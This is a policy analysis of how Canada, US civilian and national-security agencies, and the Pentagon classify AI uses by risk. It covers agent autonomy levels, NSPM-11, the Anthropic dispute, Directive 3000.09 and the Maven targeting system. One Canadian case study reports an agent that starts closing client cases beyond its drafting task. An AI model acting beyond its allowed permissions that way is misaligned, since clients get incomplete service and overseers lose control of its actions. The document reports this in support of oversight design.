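Much of officials' use of generative AI supports no administrative decision. The Government of Canada lists research, brainstorming and drafting documents as examples outside the directive. Its *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* describes how staff removed names from online consultation responses, used Microsoft's Copilot to help compile them, and then checked the text.

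The main guidance for such uses is the *Guide on the Use of Generative AI*, which the government first issued in 2023. Its FASTER principles are that use should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. The 2024 edition advises institutions to judge tools by how well they help employees, not by whether they can replace them (Government of Canada, 2024). A one-page summary for staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, warns about entering protected information and processing client cases on public tools.

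Departments have a fair amount of freedom within this guidance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) encourages departments that aren't ready to invest in AI to experiment with free and low-cost online tools, in proportion to the risk. It also recommends that each department's chief data officer take a leading role, so at least one official should know which tools the department has adopted.

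The government also promotes some general tools centrally. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, an index of its guidance, includes notices on how to set up Copilot and on adopting GCtranslate as the default AI translation tool. Translation shows how hard the directive's boundary is to enforce. Few officers would think of a translation as an automated decision system, and the directive doesn't cover translating a newsletter. Read literally, though, it would cover a machine translation of an applicant's letter that an officer reads before ruling on the application, because the software has supplied information during the decision.

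### Guidance on agents

In May 2026 the Government of Canada issued separate advice on AI agents, the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1 the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At level 2 it drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3 it books the meeting on a general instruction and logs what it did. At level 4 it watches for changes in people's calendars and reschedules within set limits.

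These levels of autonomy carry no fixed set of duties and are unrelated to the impact levels, though both scales run from one to four. An agent at the first level that suggests which benefit claims to refuse could be at impact level III. An agent at the fourth level that only reschedules meetings has no impact level, because it takes no part in an administrative decision.

The government adds two principles for agents to the FASTER list, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means limiting an agent's data, tools and permissions to what its task requires, and telling users plainly what the agent can and can't do. Recoverability means that people must be able to pause an agent, stop it and return it to a safe state, and that its actions should go into a log it can't alter.

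A person should confirm any step that changes something outside the agent, such as sending, publishing, approving or spending, unless the effect is clearly small and easy to reverse. Each agent needs a named owner. If the owner leaves, the department should pause the agent or transfer it to someone else. Managers should watch for "automation drift", in which staff gradually start treating an agent's rankings as decisions. The US principal-basis test is vulnerable to the same drift, but the Canadian directive applies from the start if the rankings inform administrative decisions.

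One of the guide's case studies is about an agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. During a surge in demand, it begins to close cases after drafting a reply, because some actions in the ticketing system close a case automatically. Nobody intended this, and some clients get incomplete service. The remedy is to limit the agent to drafting, block it from changing a case's status, and pause it automatically if it tries.

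The questionnaire's risk questions don't cover which tools an agent can use or what it may do without approval, except for a choice between full and partial automation of the decision. One question is whether the system will connect to other IT systems, but the only possible answers are yes and no, so the answer would be the same for an agent that can only read a payment database and one that can change the payments. The guide covers this difference, but it is advice, while the directive is mandatory. The directive doesn't cover an agent that tidies a department's archive, even if it could delete thousands of records, because the agent makes no decision about a client.

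The government tells departments to check early whether the directive applies to an agent. For example, an agent might look for missing fields in an application and then summarize the file for an officer. The first task is clerical, but the summary brings the agent under the directive, which applies to systems that contribute to a decision at any point. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued with partner agencies in Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers the security of agents.

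### Who checks the answers

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about it. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit research group, points out that the Canadian tool relies on self-assessment, as do similar ones from the government of Dubai and a university in Ghana. The pay assistant's department, for example, gave a generous answer about its own algorithm, which lowered the score.

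The government has written a guide to the questionnaire to improve the "consistency and quality" of the answers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Projects at levels II, III and IV must also go through peer review, a stronger check, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2024 draft of the directive, the reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. But a department that scores its system too low may put it at level I, which requires no review, so the check is missing where an underestimate would reduce the department's duties the most.

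Missing assessments are harder to detect than wrong ones, because the public website shows only those that departments completed. The government has begun a public AI Register of the systems it uses, and comparing it with the published assessments could help find missing ones. However, many systems on the register will not need an assessment. Like the US inventories, the register also may not show what staff do with a general chatbot.

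The government recognizes at least part of the problem. The topics of its latest review included monitoring how departments carry out the policy and reducing the number of excluded organizations, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Under the resulting draft, departments would send the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat a summary of how a system meets the directive's requirements before they launch it. This proposal probably survived in some form, since the tool's 2026 page refers to two reporting provisions and the 2023 directive had only one. The summaries would give the Secretariat a list of systems that departments know are covered, but no way to find those they overlooked.

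Some critics want much more. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, planning for different scenarios and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group takes nuclear power and aviation as its models.

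That would be excessive for a tool that filters résumés, and few departments have staff who could write one. It is a better fit for agents that can change records or payments, because the department would have to show what stops the agent from doing harm, and points for consultation or data quality could not make up for failing to show this. The government could limit the requirement to levels III and IV, but it would miss the agents that never receive a level.

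## US national security agencies: a tier list withdrawn

From October 2024, US military and intelligence agencies had their own tier list for national security systems, which the civilian rules exempt. President Trump withdrew it in June 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon gave general-purpose chatbots to its whole workforce and got into a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over which uses of its model to allow.

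### The 2024 framework

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Its drafters expected general-purpose AI to spread. In the text kept by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, they wrote that one shared, "multi-purpose AI capability" might do many jobs better than a separate tool for each. The framework that came with the memorandum still classified AI by use. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had three groups:

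| Group | What put a use there | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The agency's intent or purpose | Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights; making the final decision on an asylum claim; removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Agencies could not use AI this way |
| High-impact | The output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks, for instance to safety, civil liberties or national security | Labelling someone a suspected terrorist; tracking people in real time for military or police action, using only biometrics; working with dangerous biological materials | Minimum practices |
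| Affecting federal personnel | The output was a significant basis for a decision with serious effects on a service member, an employee or someone with a job offer | Hiring; promotion; diagnosing staff | The same practices, plus consultation, notice and a way to appeal |

Several of the nine prohibitions were narrower than they sound. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could also circulate an intelligence report based entirely on AI output if it warned readers. Other prohibitions covered only what was already unlawful.

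Under the US framework, a person's role could determine whether a use was banned or permitted. AI could influence an asylum ruling, which made the use high-impact, but a person had to make the ruling. In the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a listed tool out of the high-risk tier.

The test for personnel decisions was easier to meet than the principal-basis test. If a manager on a classified network weighed a chatbot's ranking of job applicants alongside interviews, that use would probably have met the test. The same use at a civilian agency could often stay out of the high-impact tier.

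The minimum practices resembled those in the 2024 civilian memo. They included realistic testing and, where feasible, an independent evaluation. An agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and to stop using a tool if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. A Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, on the same grounds as in the civilian memo or to prevent "exceptionally grave damage to national security". Agencies reported their high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. They had to publish the number of waivers, but not the high-impact uses.

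The framework had no category for general-purpose models or agents, so it classified each use of a chatbot separately, as the civilian rules do. If an intelligence analyst used a chatbot to translate a cable and then used the same chatbot to judge whether a person named in it was a terrorist, only the second use was high-impact. The framework excluded autonomous weapons because a separate Pentagon directive covers them.

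### What replaced it

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), as the memorandum is titled, has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
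- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products won't do.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable it or materially change it without the government's approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

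These pillars apply to all uses alike. NSPM-11 defines terms such as "steerability" and "controllability", but it doesn't specify which uses need testing first, how much testing is enough, or who may waive it. Apart from the broad bans under accountability, it has no list of prohibited uses.

Trump left the details to later documents. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the Office of Management and Budget had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems that was as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the civilian memo. A classified annex was due by the same date. Agencies must then bring their own policies into line and review them every year. Officials also had 120 days to draw up baseline security practices and standard testing methods. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026)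 set out how the committee is organized.

Three months after the deadline, no governance policy appears to be public. The committee may have issued one without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether national security agencies currently have risk tiers. A policy that closely followed M-25-21 would give agencies a single high-impact tier based on the principal-basis test. It would not include a list of prohibited uses, because M-25-21 doesn't have one. But the policy only has to be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate," so it could also omit the tier.

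Some Pentagon uses may still be subject to risk tiers. The 2024 framework covered AI that was part of a national security system and left all other federal AI use to the civilian rules. If the government still divides uses that way, an office chatbot on an ordinary Pentagon network would come under the current civilian rules, M-25-21.

### Whether the list mattered

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected within days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the new memorandum has no counterpart to the old framework's prohibitions, high-impact uses and minimum practices. EPIC also criticizes the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the law also protects noncitizens in the United States. The old framework covered some noncitizens, most clearly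 in its ban on letting AI make final immigration decisions.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". It also attributes dependence on single suppliers to NSM-25, and says that agencies will never use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance of Americans.

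The complaint about delay is plausible, since comparing AI with the alternatives and arranging an independent evaluation both take time. The complaint about suppliers is hard to connect with the tiers, because nothing in the framework favored a single company.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were less critical of the change than EPIC. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change" because both presidents kept people responsible for the use of AI. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new approach treats both speed and safeguards as requirements.

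They have a point about responsibility and testing, but neither replaces a tier list, which identifies the uses to check beforehand. Holding a commander responsible only establishes who answers for a harmful use. EPIC's criticism may have been premature in June, when the governance policy wasn't yet due, but it is stronger now that the deadline has passed and nothing has been published.

### Chatbots and agents for three million people

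The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had begun rapidly expanding its use of AI before Trump withdrew the framework. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become "AI-first". One of its projects, GenAI.mil, offers leading commercial models to all three million military and civilian staff. Another aims to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

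Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 2024 framework was still formally in force and required an evaluation specific to each high-impact tool's intended purpose. That would be hard in 30 days for a chatbot with three million potential users.

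By May 2026, more than 1.3 million staff had used the platform and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. The announcement also covers agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks.

The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes a tool in the platform's version of Google's Gemini that lets anyone on the staff build an agent without programming. The agent can carry out several steps and be shared with a team. The department's examples include writing reports after an exercise or operation, turning images into memos and analyzing financial data.

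The 2024 framework told agencies to review "each existing or planned use of AI". This is feasible when an office buys a tool and has to explain what it is for. On GenAI.mil, the person who builds an agent may be the only one who knows its purpose. "Hundreds of thousands" of agents means at least 200,000, more than 50 times the 3,611 uses in the 2025 civilian inventory. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would need about 100 working years. Most are probably trivial or abandoned, but a reviewer would have to look at them to know which.

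Sharing an agent makes its purpose even harder to track. Suppose a sergeant builds an agent that turns notes from an exercise into a report. Another unit copies it and adds an instruction to name the weakest soldiers, and an officer uses the names when recommending promotions. The old framework would probably have treated this as a personnel use, with notice to the soldiers and a way to appeal. But because the sergeant built the agent only to write reports and the officer saw only a report, the personnel use could go unnoticed.

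A list of uses could still govern part of this. Prohibitions are the easiest to apply because staff can obey them without testing or other preparation, as with a ban on building agents that track people for their political views. The high-impact tier is much harder because it requires an independent evaluation, which a sergeant can't arrange. The sensible rule would be to keep high-impact uses off the platform, as with a civilian agency's general chatbot.

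The department runs the platform, so it could enforce some of this itself. A language model could compare each agent's instructions with the list and flag likely matches for a person to check. The department could also restrict which records agents can read or change, which would work even when nobody has described an agent's purpose correctly. It mentions neither measure in these announcements.

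### Who sets the permitted uses

In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications", and to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts within 180 days. Under that clause, a supplier's terms can't prohibit any use the law allows.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

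These two limits were set in a private contract, and neither was on the government's own list of prohibited uses. The 2024 framework left weapons to the Pentagon's directive, and it banned tracking people solely for exercising their rights but not large-scale surveillance for other reasons. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

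The dispute began in fall 2025, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

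The department denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The denial did not settle the matter because Anthropic was also worried about legal surveillance. An agency might use AI to combine records it can lawfully hold into a detailed picture of millions of people.

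The government's best argument is that operational control should rest with the president, whom voters can remove, rather than with a software supplier, whom they can't. When an appeals court sided with the government in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that this control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Suppliers' terms would also differ, so an officer using models from eight companies might have to follow eight sets of terms.

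Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its model fails. The company accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. But a limit in one company's contract is a weak substitute for a public rule. By May the department had agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use", so Anthropic's refusal affected who supplied the models more than what the military could do with them.

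### What the courts have decided

The government acted against Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair process, and had no adequate basis for the supply chain label. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its suppliers.

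The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled the other way on 25 September, in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

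The two courts weighed the unpredictability of language models differently. The California court saw no reason to single out Anthropic for a weakness that all such models share. At the appeals court's hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company were together enough reason to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. By that reasoning, the department could exclude almost any language model if it distrusted the developer.

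For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, while other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

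A rehearing may not determine who sets the permitted uses, because both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier it is in dispute with, and neither requires a company to drop its limits. NSPM-11 puts more pressure on suppliers. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to prevent the use of a system. It is unclear whether this policy covers limits like Anthropic's, which existed only on paper, but the government will probably read it that way.

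Nguyen thinks Congress should be the one to set limits on national security AI, and could write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into defense legislation. A statute would bind every agency and apply to every supplier's model, and an "any lawful use" clause could not override it. But a ban on *unlawful* surveillance would add little unless Congress also decided which new kinds of surveillance are unlawful.

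## Weapon systems: classifying by autonomy

The Pentagon sorts weapons into tiers by autonomy, based on whether a person or the machine picks the target. Classifying them by use would help little, because every weapon has the same broad use, applying force. A weapon that picks its own targets generally needs approval from some of the department's most senior officials.

The rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first version came out in November 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and the 2023 version keeps its central definition almost word for word. One reason the department gave for the new version was that its procedures require it to update directives periodically.

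### Three kinds of weapon

| Category | Who picks the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only those | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches |
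| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further intervention once someone has activated it | A drone that searches an area and attacks any radar it finds |

An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. The supervision matters mainly because it can exempt the weapon from senior approval. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

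Under Department of Defense definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank them by priority, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the target. That target can be a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

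Some weapons meet both of the main definitions. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and attack targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who only supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The drones are apparently capable of autonomy, but their users run them as semi-autonomous weapons.

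The tier of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intention, much as it does in the EU. The weapon avoids senior approval only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. The Pentagon also regulates later changes, which the EU leaves to its rules on customers. A commander must get senior approval before modifying a weapon or using it in a new way, if the change would take it out of the exempt categories.

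### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The officials need to see plans for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training of operators and a plan for monitoring the weapon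 in service. The tests must also show that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
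- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio

A weapon that selects people as targets never qualifies for an exemption, even if it guards a base and an operator supervises it. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

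A weapon's size does not affect whether it needs senior review. A missile that can destroy a large building is exempt if an officer chooses the building, while a small drone that chooses which truck to attack needs both approvals. This is reasonable because the rules are meant to prevent unintended attacks, and other rules govern how much force the military may use. Having an operator choose the target exempts a weapon from the senior review, but a hiring tool stays in the EU's high-risk tier even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

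The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law that requires the secretary to give notice of such waivers. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the law.

Little is public about how the review works in practice. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a news site, that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and almost three years later DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon still said little about the review. Tan knows of no report that the United States has authorized a fully autonomous weapon for attack, and of no official statement that it hasn't.

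### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The design of every semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The Pentagon has never defined the phrase. According to Tan, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

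The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over desert that contains only enemy air defenses has exercised judgment in choosing the place, time and weapon. Launching it over a city would require much more care, because the commander could not know what else the drone might find.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive doesn't require that, though it may be current practice. An autonomous weapon by definition selects and attacks targets without further intervention, and the directive sets out how to get one approved.

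The standard is mainly about design and training. A weapon must let people use their judgment, and the military must train them to do so, but the standard sets no minimum decision time or amount of information. A fixed number of seconds would make no sense for a system that has to stop a missile. Without any minimum, though, it is hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to say when a weapon falls short of the standard.

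### Where a general-purpose model falls

The directive has no category for general-purpose models, and a model's status depends on what it is part of. The directive also excludes much military AI, including cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system.

| What the model does | Status |
|---|---|
| Flies an armed drone and chooses what it attacks | Autonomous weapon, with senior review |
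| Guides an armed drone to a target that an operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous weapon, with no senior review |
| Flies an unarmed drone that photographs possible targets | Outside the directive |
| Breaks into an enemy's computer network on its own | Outside the directive |
| Proposes targets to officers, who approve or reject them | Unclear |

The first row still appears to be hypothetical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models within autonomous weapons. A program that used one would have trouble meeting the requirements. AI in weapons must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and pass tests within them, but a general-purpose model has no particular use. The technology must also be explainable to the staff who work with it, which is hard with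 a "black box" like Claude.

The directive entirely excludes AI agents that attack computer networks (fourth row), even if they choose their targets and act without approval. An attack by such an agent on a power grid could kill people.

The last row matters most at present, because militaries already use software to propose targets. One reading is that such software is not a weapon system and lies outside the directive, because it fires nothing and only displays a list on a screen. The other reading is that it is part of a weapon system. The directive takes that term from the department's dictionary of military terms, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to function. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also mentions pointing out and prioritizing targets.

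Under either reading, the directive does not require a senior review as long as an officer approves the targets. But only the second reading would require the software to undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most important American example of such software. The Pentagon built it up for intelligence and targeting, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Bondar and Mande at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record. It is now effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

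The United States used Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake in which the girls' school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time, although Trump's order to stop using the company's technology came the day before the war began.

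AI's part in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

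Palantir and the officials could both be right. If a database still listed the school as a military site, the software may have passed that entry on as its makers intended, and officers may have trusted it more than they should have. Outdated data can also cause such a mistake without any AI. Judging whether Maven made the mistake more likely would require knowing whether it proposed the school as a target, whether it had newer images that contradicted the label, and how long anyone looked at the file. Only the Pentagon and perhaps its contractors can answer those questions.

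The pace of the strikes doesn't settle it either. Careful review may be possible even at a thousand targets a day, or about one every 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once and the military may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

The investigation's findings would probably not change Maven's tier. If an officer approved each target, the software was at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The 2024 framework, still formally in force in March, might have covered Maven as a high-impact use, because a list of targets can be a principal basis for decisions that put lives at risk. Since Trump withdrew that framework in June, no published US risk tier clearly covers software that proposes targets.

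Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September worried about this kind of software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In Ukraine, AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Mysyshyn told lawmakers that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

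The principal-basis test for US civilian agencies depends on how much the official relied on the AI. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent test, so an officer who approves every target the AI proposes counts as selecting the targets just as much as one who rejects half of them.

### What the definition should cover

CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The existing definition depends on what a system does, so software that selects targets and directs drones to attack them could already meet it. But Bondar and Mande think officials still read it as referring to the drone or the missile. Under their proposed definition, a munition and the software that directs it could both be autonomous weapons if they can select and attack targets with no further human involvement.

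Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single drone strike can take three to six people to carry out, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so they see software that coordinates the drones as the only way to keep up. They expect such software eventually to make decisions at every step from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. If the directive covered only the drones, it would miss the software that makes the decision to kill.

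Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from every attack. They also want a wider definition, so that the rules develop along with the technology.

Their definition still applies only to systems that act without further intervention, so it would not have covered Maven in Iran if officers approved every target. But they also write that any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would be in scope. That is much broader and might include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries to an air base. The two statements lead to very different tiers, and the narrower one mainly covers software that the United States isn't known to have fielded.

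Tan thinks the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, though the proposed changes are not small. One is to clarify how specific a "specific target group" must be. A brigade might send a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for each tank, they may still be attacking the group that the brigade selected, or they may be selecting new targets themselves, which would make them autonomous. The directive doesn't make clear which is the case, or who is responsible if a drone hits the wrong vehicle.

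Tan also asks the Pentagon to decide where "agentic warfare" fits in its categories. The company Scale AI uses the term for warfare in which AI agents analyze incoming data, propose plans to commanders and carry out multistep actions. It isn't clear which category, if any, these agents belong in. Like Bondar and Mande, Tan expects that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon.

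The two papers therefore agree on the problem and differ mainly on whether to rewrite the central definition. For software like Maven, a small change would do more than a new definition of autonomy. The Pentagon could state that software which proposes targets is part of a weapon system. The software would then need the same testing and legal review as semi-autonomous weapons, without going to the three senior officials each time. Officers could still rush their approvals, which the Pentagon could begin to address by recording how long they spend on each proposal and how often they reject one.

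The UK does not have to draw this boundary because the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to defense AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. Projects get a risk rating, and those with higher ratings need approval from more senior people, up to ministers for the most serious. Targeting software would be in scope, and the harm a mistake could do would count toward its rating even if an officer approved every target. But as with Canada's questionnaire, a general-purpose model is hard to rate because any headquarters can put it to new uses.

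### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum in which Trump withdrew the 2024 framework, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version seems to be still in force. Two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio described it as the current rule. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without releasing it, but it published both earlier ones.

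The delay has not slowed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. An internal memo of 30 November requires the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadlines Vincent reports cover the choice of a commander, new career fields and talks with Congress, but none is for a new directive.

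Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that a rushed revision will weaken the rules. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried. He told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

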